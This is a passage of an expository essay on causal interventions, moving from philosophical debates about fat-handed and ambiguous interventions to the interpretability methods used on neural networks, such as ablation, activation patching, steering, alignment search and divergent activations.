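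We could also drop one variable from the model, but this only hides the choice of what the extra hour replaces. If we leave out $O$, we can raise $E$ by an hour while holding $W$ and $S$ fixed, and the hour comes from everything else. If we leave out $S$ instead, it comes from sleep. Two researchers who drop different variables could therefore both report "the effect of an extra hour of exercise, other things equal" and mean different effects.

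The hours spent on a day's activities add up to 24 whatever anyone does, but some fixed sums hold only if nobody intervenes, so they are not constraints. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) discusses a chemical reaction in which an enzyme is either free or bound to another molecule. Without intervention, the two amounts always add up to the same total, but an experimenter can break this relation by holding the amount of free enzyme at a chosen level.

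Janzing and Garrido Mejia also show that combining variables can obscure the direction of causation. Suppose that $X_1$ causes $Y_1$ and that $Y_2$ causes $X_2$, with

$$Y_1 := X_1, \qquad X_2 := Y_2.$$

Let $\bar X$ be the average of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and let $\bar Y$ be the average of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Raising $X_1$ by 2 raises both averages by 1, so $\bar X$ seems to cause $\bar Y$. Raising $X_2$ by 2 also raises $\bar X$ by 1 but leaves $\bar Y$ unchanged. Raising $Y_2$ by 2 raises both averages, so $\bar Y$ seems to cause $\bar X$.

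Their solution is to define causation by the simple actions that are available. $X$ causes $Y$ when every such action either changes $X$ and preserves the relation between $X$ and $Y$, or preserves $X$ and changes the relation. This would seem to make total cholesterol a cause of heart disease in a clinic whose only drugs act on LDL. If the clinic acquired a drug that raised HDL, total cholesterol would no longer count as a cause, because that drug changes both the total and its relation to heart disease. The definition may be a reasonable way to decide what the clinic should measure, but it is less attractive as an account of what causes heart disease, since acquiring a new drug doesn't change how arteries work.

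### Thirst and the brain

Philosophers have argued about such constraints mostly when discussing the mind. Suppose someone is thirsty and drinks some water. A pattern of activity in their brain *realises* the thirst, meaning that being thirsty consists in having that pattern or another that would do the same job. Many philosophers hold that mental states *supervene* on physical states, meaning that two people can't differ mentally without differing physically.

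This is a problem for theories that define causation by interventions. In Woodward's original definition, an intervention on thirst may affect drinking only through thirst. But anything that changes the thirst also changes the brain activity that realises it. The brain activity is not an effect of the thirst, and it influences whether the person drinks. So the intervention seems to be fat-handed, meaning that it also affects drinking by a second route. Holding the brain activity fixed would block that route, but then the thirst couldn't change either. If no proper intervention on thirst is possible, these theories imply that thirst never causes anyone to drink. The same argument applies to anything else that supervenes on smaller-scale properties, such as the temperature of a gas.

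Woodward's *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) defends the view that a property can be a cause even though it supervenes on others and isn't identical to them, and amends his definition of an intervention to allow this. In the published version, as quoted in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* (Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel 2020), an intervention on a higher-level variable "should be treated as automatically changing" whatever that variable supervenes on. An intervention on thirst can then still qualify even though it also acts through the brain activity. Woodward's *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) again rejects the requirement that an intervention on a higher-level variable leave the lower level unchanged.

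I think Woodward is right to reject it. Asking for a change in thirst without any change in the brain is like asking for a higher total cholesterol with the same LDL and HDL. But if every intervention changes both the thirst and the brain activity, as the amendment allows, no experiment can show that the thirst made a difference that the brain activity didn't. Gebharter (2024) examines a different premise of the objection, that supervenience is strict. If supervenience had exceptions, an intervention could in principle change a mental state alone.

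The amendment also doesn't remove the ambiguity. If several patterns of brain activity could realise thirst, supposing that someone had been thirsty doesn't specify which pattern they would have had. This matters only if some of those patterns would not have led the person to drink. Similarly, the effect of extra cholesterol depends on whether it is LDL or HDL.

### Finding the parts that matter

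Neuroscientists also intervene on wholes and parts to find out which parts of a system are responsible for what it does. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for this in 2007. Roughly, a part's activity belongs to the mechanism if an ideal intervention on the part changes what the whole does, and one on the whole changes what the part does.

Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, points out that on Woodward's theory, passing this test would show that the part and the whole cause each other, but there are good arguments that wholes and their parts don't stand in causal relations. Romero's solution is that the interventions are fat-handed. An experimenter who stimulates some neurons changes both the neurons and the activity of the whole brain region, so we can explain why the two change together without supposing that either causes the other.

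Fat-handed interventions alone don't identify the right parts, though. Baumgartner and colleagues illustrate this with an amplifier that contains two transistors, each of which boosts the signal. One heat sink cools the first transistor, and another is broken and disconnected. Turning on the voltage makes the amplifier boost the signal and also warms the working heat sink, but that heat sink contributes nothing to the boost. A hammer blow that smashed both the disconnected heat sink and the first transistor would reduce the boost, but this wouldn't show that the disconnected heat sink had contributed to it.

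Woodward's amended definition can't exclude these cases without circularity, because it applies only if we already know which parts the whole's behaviour supervenes on. Baumgartner and colleagues instead require an intervention to be *horizontally surgical*. An intervention on a part is horizontally surgical with respect to the whole when:

- it causes a change in the part;
- if it changes both the part and the whole, they change at the same time;
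- it directly changes at most one behaviour at each level below the whole.

The working heat sink fails the test because it warms up only after the transistor does. The hammer fails because it directly changes two things at the same level.

Baumgartner and colleagues prove that if a horizontally surgical intervention changes both a part and the whole, the part belongs to the mechanism. They assume that any change in the whole requires a simultaneous change in some relevant part at every lower level, and that simultaneous changes don't cause each other. Suppose that a needle in a rat's hippocampus simultaneously disrupts the rat's mental map of a maze and the oxygen concentration in a blood vessel, and that the oxygen concentration is irrelevant to the map. The first assumption implies that something relevant at the same level as the oxygen concentration, such as the firing of some neurons,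 changed at that moment too. The second implies that neither the firing nor the oxygen concentration changed because of the other. The needle must therefore have changed both directly, so it was not horizontally surgical.

The proof is sound given its assumptions, but the test is hard to apply. A researcher who measured only the map and the oxygen level could easily think the needle had changed just one thing. Even a researcher who measured everything would have to decide whether the firing of many neurons counts as one behaviour or many.

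### Dong's criterion

Ambiguous and fat-handed interventions can both give inconsistent results, but Dong argues that they call for different responses. On Dong's proposal, an intervention on $X$ is *well-defined* for studying its effect on $Y$ when it meets two conditions:

1. $X$ would have a sufficiently definite effect on $Y$ under ideal interventions, even if nobody can carry them out.
2. Researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they have, directly or indirectly.

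Obesity may meet both conditions. Diet and exercise are fat-handed ways of changing it, but researchers can subtract the side effects if they know how large they are. Dong adds that obesity could still fail the first condition if body fat causes disease in very different ways in different people, which is a question for physiologists.

A variable can also fail the first condition because people disagree about what it consists of. Dong's example is race, which some people hold depends by definition on the race of a person's ancestors. On that view, supposing that a girl had been of a different race means supposing that some of her ancestors had been too. On other views, her ancestors could stay as they were. The disagreement is about which constraint holds, so more data on the girl or her ancestors wouldn't resolve it.

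Total cholesterol fails the first condition for heart disease, because even an ideal intervention on it could have very different effects. To see when a sum avoids this problem, let each point of LDL change an outcome by $a$ and each point of HDL change it by $b$. If the total changes by $\Delta T$, the outcome changes by

$$a\,\Delta L + b\,\Delta H = b\,\Delta T + (a - b)\,\Delta L.$$

The effect depends on the total alone only if $a = b$, but in the invented example $a = 0.10$ and $b = -0.15$. Another outcome might respond equally to both kinds of cholesterol, and an intervention on the total could then be well-defined for that outcome. This is why Dong defines the criterion relative to a particular effect.

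If we hold HDL fixed, as Beckers and colleagues do when they disconnect only LDL, the question about heart disease has a definite answer, namely that the patient's risk would have been 2 points higher. Dong objects that this is an intervention on LDL, not on total cholesterol. That seems right, since anyone who wants to know the effect of LDL can ask about it directly.

Dong doesn't require researchers to give up every ambiguous variable, since broad variables are often easier to measure and some ambiguity may be tolerable. The criterion, which Dong concedes is only a sketch, doesn't specify how much. One way to get a single answer is to weight the possible changes by how common they are. Suppose LDL usually accounts for 15 points of a 20-point rise in total cholesterol in one population and 10 points in another. With the invented effect sizes, the risk rises by 0.75 points in the first population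 and falls by 0.5 in the second. Each figure could help predict heart disease where people's diets stay much the same, but neither applies to a patient who takes a drug that raises only HDL.

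## What patching, ablation and steering suppose

Researchers who overwrite an activation in a neural network know exactly what they changed, unlike a doctor who lowers a patient's cholesterol with a diet and can't be sure what else the diet changed. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that researchers can measure and set every number in the network with perfect precision.

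A network fits the definition of a structural causal model. Its background condition is the input $x$, and its equations are the calculations that its weights define, where the weights are the numbers it learned in training. If $h_\ell$ is the activation of layer $\ell$ and $y$ is the output, then

$$h_1 := f_0(x), \qquad h_{\ell+1} := f_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad y := f_L(h_L).$$

To find out what the output would have been if $h_\ell$ had been some vector $c$, we replace the equation for $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell := c$ and run the later layers. Pearl's abduction step takes no work, because the experimenter chose the input. The replacement also meets Woodward's conditions, since it cuts $h_\ell$ off from the earlier layers and affects the output only through $h_\ell$. Modularity holds too, because overwriting an activation leaves the weights alone. (If a program then picks a word at random from the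 output probabilities, the random draw is another background condition, and we have to hold it fixed as well.)

So the question of what would happen if a vector were different has an exact answer. But researchers usually want to know about a concept, such as a day of the week, and the network's equations aren't labelled with concepts.

### If the network had represented Wednesday

Suppose a language model completes "Today is Monday. Tomorrow is" with "Tuesday", and we ask how it would have completed the text if it had represented Wednesday instead of Monday. If the completion would have been "Thursday", this suggests that the model stores the current day somewhere and calculates the next one from it.

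A language model splits its input into tokens, which are roughly words, and computes a separate vector for each token at every layer. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. The supposition about Wednesday therefore leaves several things open:

- which vector to insert, since "Today is Wednesday" and its German translation produce different vectors that may both represent Wednesday;
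- how much of the old vector to keep, such as the information that the sentence is in English;
- whether to change one layer and position or every place where the network stores the day;
- whether the input would have mentioned Wednesday too.

Total cholesterol had the same problem. We can set the vector exactly, but the concept doesn't tell us which vector to set.

### Two copies of a number

A network with two internal variables shows how much the choice can matter. Both variables copy the input, and the output falls sharply if they disagree:

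$$h_1 := x, \qquad h_2 := x, \qquad y := h_1 + h_2 - 3\,|h_1 - h_2|.$$

When nobody intervenes, the copies agree and the output is $2x$. Suppose $x = 1$. What would the output have been if the network had represented the number 3?

| | $x$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Set only $h_1$ to 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Set both to 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Run again with $x = 3$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

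Setting only $h_1$ is surgery in Pearl's sense. It breaks one equation and leaves the input and the other copy unchanged. Rerunning the network with $x = 3$ is backtracking to the input, because every equation still holds and the change in $h_1$ comes from a change in the background condition.

Setting both copies is also surgery, because $x$ is still 1. It gives the same output as the rerun only because nothing else carries information about $x$ to the output. If the network had a third copy that also affected the output, the two outputs could differ.

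The network would output −2 if $h_1$ alone were 3. But that output is a poor guide to what the network does with the number 3, because no input produces 3 in one copy and 1 in the other.

### What each operation inserts

Researchers change activations in several standard ways, which differ in the value they insert and how much of the old value they keep. The last column of the table gives the output of the two-copy network when $x = 1$, assuming that the inputs 1, 2 and 3 are equally common and that any source run has $x = 3$. Every operation except the subspace interchange acts on $h_1$ alone.

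| Operation | Value inserted | What survives of the old value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Nothing | −2 |
| Mean ablation | The average over a dataset (here 2) | Nothing | 0 |
| Resample ablation | The value from a randomly chosen input | Nothing | 2, 0 or −2 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least damage on average (here 2.5) | Nothing | −1 |
| Activation patching | The value from a chosen source run | Whatever the two runs have in common | −2 |
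| Subspace interchange | The source run's value in one subspace | Everything outside that subspace | 6 |
| Steering | The old value plus a chosen vector (here 2) | All of it, but shifted | −2 |

An *ablation* is meant to show what the network would do without a component. But the component's activation must still have some value, so the researcher has to choose one to represent its absence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they consider the mean slightly more principled. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why zero can be disruptive. Components in a language model add their outputs to a running total that later components take as input, so removing even an irrelevant component's usual contribution can disrupt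 the later ones.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. It can delete information the network needs, or it can insert misleading information that either makes the network treat the input as a different one or conflicts with what the other components carry. The two-copy network seems to be a case of conflict, since $h_2$ still contains all the information about $x$. Yet the average squared error in the output is about 75 with zero ablation, 13 with resample ablation and 7 with mean ablation.

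Li and Janson's *optimal ablation* inserts the constant that keeps the network's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. They present it as a measure of how well the network could have performed without the component. They tested it on the language model GPT-2-small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Because the optimal constant contains no information about the particular sentence either, the extra damage from the other methods must come from what they insert. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation doesn't remove the conflict entirely. In the two-copy network, it still leaves an error of about 4.7.

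*Activation patching* uses a second prompt to specify the change. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers first run it on "The Louvre is in" and save an activation. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite the same activation with the saved one, and check whether the output moves towards "Paris". Since both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, the patch changes the landmark and keeps the rest. A source prompt in Italian about the Colosseum would change the language and keep the landmark. The choice of source prompt therefore determines which facts about the original run survive, much as context in conversation determines what a counterfactual supposition leaves unchanged.

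*Steering* adds a vector $v$ to the activation, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h := h + \alpha v.$$

Some researchers steer along a curved path instead of a straight one. Either way, the new activation still depends on the earlier layers, as $B$ did when we raised it by adding 2 to the value its equation gave. On a single run, steering has the same effect as overwriting $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, but steering produces a different vector on a different input. Steering also doesn't necessarily remove anything, so if we add a direction that stands for Wednesday, the activation may represent both Monday and Wednesday, unless the direction also leads away from Monday.

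### What stays behind

All these operations leave the input and the earlier layers unchanged. If we overwrite the last token's vector in a middle layer, "Monday" is still in the prompt and the earlier layers. It may also still be in the vectors for other tokens, and attention heads in later layers can copy it from there.

These leftovers can hide the effect of a patch. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two directions of patching between a *clean* prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a *corrupted* prompt, which doesn't. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, while denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to see what restores it.

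The firing squad shows why noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose both riflemen shoot in the clean run, neither shoots in the corrupted run, and one shot is enough to kill. If we noise the first rifleman, the second still shoots and the prisoner dies, so the first seems not to matter. If we denoise the first rifleman, his shot alone kills the prisoner, so he seems to matter. The results are reversed if it takes two shots to kill. We change only the first rifleman each time, but the second shoots when we start from the clean run and not when we start from the corrupted one.

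According to *PatchLens* (2026), an unchanged output means that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. It may have been, but the patched activation could have encoded it too, just as both riflemen received the order.

The network may also compensate for a change. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, certain attention heads promote the correct name. When researchers disable one of them, backup heads that normally contribute little make up for part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda report an estimate of about 70%, so a head that contributes 10 units appears to contribute only 3.

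The backup's response is an effect of the ablation, so it belongs in the answer to "what would have happened if this head had been disabled?" but not in the answer to "what was this head contributing?". To answer the second question, we need to hold the backup at its actual value, as Halpern and Pearl did with Billy's rock when they asked whether Suzy's throw broke the bottle. With *path patching*, the experimenter can do this by freezing other components so that a change reaches only a chosen later one. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that reviewers of a patching study check for redundant components and confirm that the patched parts match the causal claim.

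### Swapping part of a vector

Patching a whole vector changes everything that differs between the two runs. If the source prompt about Wednesday is also longer or more formal, the patch may carry over its length or formality too. To change only the day, we need to find the part of the vector that represents it.

That part need not be a set of individual neurons. In *distributed alignment search*, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, researchers rotate the vector into new coordinates, swap some of these, and rotate back. Let $h(b)$ be the activation on a base input $b$, and let $h(s_1), \dots, h(s_k)$ be the activations on $k$ source inputs, one for each concept they want to change. The new activation is

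$$h^* = R^{-1}\Big(P_0 R\,h(b) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j R\,h(s_j)\Big).$$

Here $R$ is the rotation, $P_j$ picks out the subspace for concept $j$, and $P_0$ picks out everything that keeps its value from the base run. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this a "soft" intervention because the part in $P_0$ still depends on the base input through the original equations.

In the two-copy network, we can rotate $(h_1, h_2)$ into a sum and a difference:

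$$\frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

If we take the sum from the run with $x = 3$ and keep the difference from the run with $x = 1$, the new coordinates are $6/\sqrt 2$ and 0. Rotating back gives $(3, 3)$, and the output is 6. This single swap changes both copies, though neither neuron alone would have been the right target.

To find the rotation, researchers write down an algorithm that the network might be using and work out what it would output after each swap. They then adjust $R$ step by step, leaving the network's weights unchanged, until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the two outputs match. Researchers must also choose the size of each subspace in the original method, but the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023)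 learns it during the search.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. Accuracy was 100% with a learned rotation and 73% with the best alignment to individual neurons. Guessing would give about 50%.

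Their other experiment shows that a perfect score can still mislead us about what we changed. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another when the sentences differ by one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a subspace that behaved exactly as if it stored whether one word entails the other. But they could split it almost perfectly into two parts that stored the identities of the two words. The two words determine whether one entails the other, just as the items on a restaurant bill determine its total. Anyone who swaps the entailment relation therefore also swaps at least one word, and the supposition "if the first word had entailed the second" doesn't specify which.

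### When a vector counts as a concept

The theory behind these experiments, *causal abstraction*, specifies when a simple algorithm is a correct description of a network. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network $\mathcal{N}$ into states of the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input $x$ and every permitted intervention $I$,

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_I(x)\big) = \mathcal{A}_{\tau(I)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

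Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

For the two-copy network, a natural algorithm stores the input as a number $K$ and outputs $2K$. Suppose we align $K$ with $h_1$ alone. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 give nine pairs of base and source runs. The network's output matches the algorithm's only in the three pairs where both runs have the same input. If we align $K$ with both copies together, the outputs match in all nine pairs.

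On this second alignment, the state with 3 in one copy and 1 in the other doesn't correspond to any value of $K$. In general, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave the translation of an intermediate part undefined for values that no input produces. This gives "if the network had represented 3" a fairly precise meaning. We find a value that the aligned part takes on some input where the algorithm stores a 3, and insert it while the rest of the network keeps its equations. The value comes from a run in which no equation fails, as in backtracking, but inserting it is surgery. When we swap a subspace, only the swapped part has to come from such a run, so the combined vector may be one that the network never produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) investigates this possibility.

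The meaning of the supposition now depends on the alignment. Researchers usually choose the algorithm before searching for an alignment that fits it, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". A good fit is evidence for the algorithm only if a bad algorithm would have fitted worse.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this condition fails if the search may use any invertible map instead of only rotations. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it:

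- there are at most countably many inputs, as with finite strings of text;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

The result is possible because, if each activation identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the base and source inputs after a swap, look up what the algorithm would output, and return an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map is then doing the computation attributed to the network. We could therefore get any answer we liked about Wednesday by choosing an algorithm that gives it.

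The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps and tested them on examples outside the training data. They used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The smaller models never learn to complete these sentences correctly, yet the flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

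Geiger, Wu and colleagues had already noticed a mild form of this problem. When they applied rotations to random networks, accuracy stayed at chance for small networks but rose as they made the hidden layer much larger than the input.

One response is to allow only rotations, but this assumes that networks store concepts in flat subspaces, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are not stored that way. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one competing team made substantial gains in locating concepts by using non-linear maps. These maps may have found concepts that rotations miss, or they may have supplied some of the computation themselves. Running the same search on a network with random weights would help to distinguish these explanations, since a high score there can't reflect anything the network has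 learned.

### Stating what the experiment estimates

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many disagreements about such experiments arise because researchers don't say what they are trying to measure. They want researchers to state each study's *estimand* (the quantity that would answer its question) and *intervention class* (the set of manipulations that the claim is about), and to say which rival explanations the evidence can't tell apart.

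Their main example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. Let $y$ be whether the model refuses and $h$ an activation. They distinguish three questions:

| Question | What researchers compare or look for | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Does the activation predict refusal? | $p(y \mid h)$ with $p(y)$ | Refusal can be read from this layer |
| Does changing the activation change refusal? | $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$ | This change affects refusal on the prompts tested |
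| The model complied with a particular harmful prompt $x_0$. What change would have made it refuse? | An $\tilde h$ for which the model refuses $x_0$ | This change would have caused refusal on this run |

None of these answers shows that the activation is *the* mechanism of refusal. Similarly, if adding a vector makes a model refuse more often, we can use it to control refusal, but it may also change other concepts, and other vectors might work just as well.

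In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the method supports, often because of words such as "encodes". The researchers note that such words may just be a convention of the field.

They also hold that the third kind of question requires researchers to specify what stays fixed, which patching alone doesn't do. For a fully specified vector, that seems too demanding, because the network's own equations settle the matter and anyone can rerun the prompt to check. The requirement is reasonable for concepts and for components that are supposed to be absent. Joshi and colleagues themselves express the claim that a component was necessary as

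$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0),$$

which says that setting the component $S$ to zero would have changed the output. But zero is only one of the values that could stand for the component's absence, and the mean or the optimal constant might leave the output as it was.

Researchers who followed this advice in a study of the days of the week might ask how much the probability of "Thursday" rises, on average over a stated set of prompts about Monday, when they replace the activation in a particular subspace, at a particular layer and token, with its value from the matching prompt about Wednesday. They would ask this instead of what the model would have output "if it had represented Wednesday". They would also state whether they change the day at other tokens and whether later components may respond to the change.

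## When an intervention creates states the network never reaches

Setting only one copy to 3 in the two-copy network produced the activation $(3, 1)$, which no input produces. A layer's *natural distribution* consists of the activations it computes on ordinary inputs without intervention, and an activation outside that distribution is *divergent*. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant, Simon Jerome Han, Alexa Tartaglini and Christopher Potts ask how common divergent activations are and when they undermine the conclusions researchers draw from an intervention.

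### Mixing coordinates

Suppose that the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take two of them, $c + u$ and $c + v$, and build a patched activation from the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other. The result is $c + (u_1, v_2)$, and its distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{u_1^2 + v_2^2}.$$

If $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, both original activations lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched one lies $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural activation.

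Grant and colleagues prove that coordinate patching always stays within a set of activations if and only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. If the set contains every combination, it contains any activation that patching can produce. For the converse, suppose that patching never leaves the set, and pick any value $t_1$ that the first coordinate takes in the set, any value $t_2$ that the second takes, and so on. Start from an activation whose first coordinate is $t_1$, patch in $t_2$ from another activation, then $t_3$, and so on up to $t_d$. Every step stays inside the set, so the set contains $(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_d)$. A convex set with this property must be a box with its sides parallel to the axes. Gallow imposes the same condition on the variables in a causal model, requiring that every combination of their values be possible.

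Whether a set meets the condition depends on which coordinates we use. In the two-copy network, patching one neuron can move the state off the line $h_1 = h_2$, where the natural activations lie, but swapping the sum of the two neurons never does.

### Divergence in language models

The theorem guarantees that some pair of activations will produce a divergent one, but it doesn't determine how often this happens or how far away the result is. Grant and colleagues therefore measured three methods on language models from the Llama family:

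- *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. They applied it in 100 contexts, at four token positions and at every layer.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features. They compared 2,000 of its reconstructions with natural activations.
- For distributed alignment search, which learns the subspace to swap, they compared 1,000 patched activations with natural ones.

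Grant and colleagues mainly measured the *earth mover's distance*, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with the natural activations that each intervention was meant to imitate. The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid, since the difference may not affect what the network does.

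Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under assumptions about how a network's weights were initialised and trained, a steered activation has zero probability of matching an activation that any prompt produces. There are only countably many prompts, so they produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space. Even if someone chooses a steering vector to force a match at one token, the activation at the next token will almost surely not match. In a causal model, backtracking to the input therefore almost never determines what would have happened "if the activation had been this steered vector", because no input produces that activation.

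However, an exact match is a very strict standard. Adding a tiny random vector to a natural activation would also almost surely create one that no prompt produces exactly, though the network might behave just as before. Mishra and colleagues conclude that success in steering a model towards harmful behaviour doesn't show that a prompt could do the same. That is right, but a prompt could still produce the same behaviour through different activations.

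Some interventions keep activations much closer to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that after steering, patching and adding noise in Gemma 3, activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. For pairs of natural activations, the middle 90% of values were between 0.997 and 1.000 for similarity and between 0.90 and 1.11 for length. These results suggest that the interventions did not grossly disrupt the activations, but they are a weak test of divergence. Natural activations at these positions all point in nearly the same direction, so a patch could make a large change along a direction in which they hardly vary and still leave the similarity above 0.99.

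### A decision through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues built a small circuit to show how a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. It takes an activation $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ and computes three units, where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &:= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &:= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &:= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
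\end{aligned}$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and the circuit assigns an input to class A if the score is positive and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. To turn B into A, we add the difference between the class averages, which is

$$(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) - (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5).$$

| | Activation | $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
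| A, case 2 | $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The patch changes the decision to A in both cases. In case 1 it does so entirely through $u_3$, which is 0 on every natural activation. Grant and colleagues call this a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations but becomes active under an intervention and affects the output. An experimenter who saw only the decision would think the patch had reproduced whatever normally makes the circuit answer A. In case 2 the patched activation is also divergent, but the decision changes through $u_1$, which the circuit also uses on one of A's natural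 activations.

To confirm that divergence explains the result, Grant and colleagues project the patched activations onto the region between A's natural activations. The score falls to 0, and they infer that the patch had worked through divergence rather than the circuit's normal mechanism.

This inference is wrong. Both patched activations project to the average of class A, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which is not a natural activation in the example. The circuit gives this point a score of 0 and does not assign it to A, although every other point on the line between A's two natural activations has a positive score. The projection also removes the effect in case 2, where no hidden pathway was involved. Moving each patched activation to the nearest natural activation of class A would be no better as a test, because the score would then be positive whatever the patch had done.

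The table is better evidence because it shows that $u_3$ is active only in case 1. We can also hold $u_3$ at 0, its value on every natural activation, while we apply the patch. The score then falls to 0 in case 1 and stays at 0.25 in case 2. Grant and colleagues suggest checking which units switch on, though they list this alongside projection as a possible safeguard.

### Harm depends on the claim

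A divergent activation makes no difference to a later computation that ignores the divergence. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$. Such a $v$ belongs to the *null-space* of $W$. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any function $\psi$, such as the rest of the network. The *behavioural null-space* of $\psi$ for a set of activations $X$ is

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X\}.$$

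For example, suppose a later layer uses only the sign of a variable $b$, and $b$ is 4 on inputs where another variable $a$ is high and 1 where $a$ is low. Patching $b$ from an input where $a$ is low into one where $a$ is high combines a high $a$ with $b = 1$, which never happens naturally. The sign of $b$ is still positive, so the output doesn't change, and the result doesn't undermine the claim that the researcher has found the direction for $b$.

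The same divergence can matter for a more detailed claim about what individual weights contribute. Let one row of $W$ be $(1, -1)$ and let $v = (1, 1)$. Adding $v$ changes the two weights' contributions by 1 and −1. These changes cancel, so the row's output stays the same, but anyone measuring the individual contributions would get the wrong answer.

In a conference talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish claiming to have found *a* pathway that does something from claiming to have found *the* pathway that does it. Case 1 of their circuit supports the claim that $u_3$ can produce the answer A, but not the claim that the circuit normally produces A through $u_3$. The weaker claim may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output.

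Even then, a patch that seems harmless can have effects in other contexts, which Grant and colleagues call *dormant behavioural changes*. They extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a context variable $k$:

$$y_A := u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B := 0.25, \qquad y_C := u_3 + k - 1.$$

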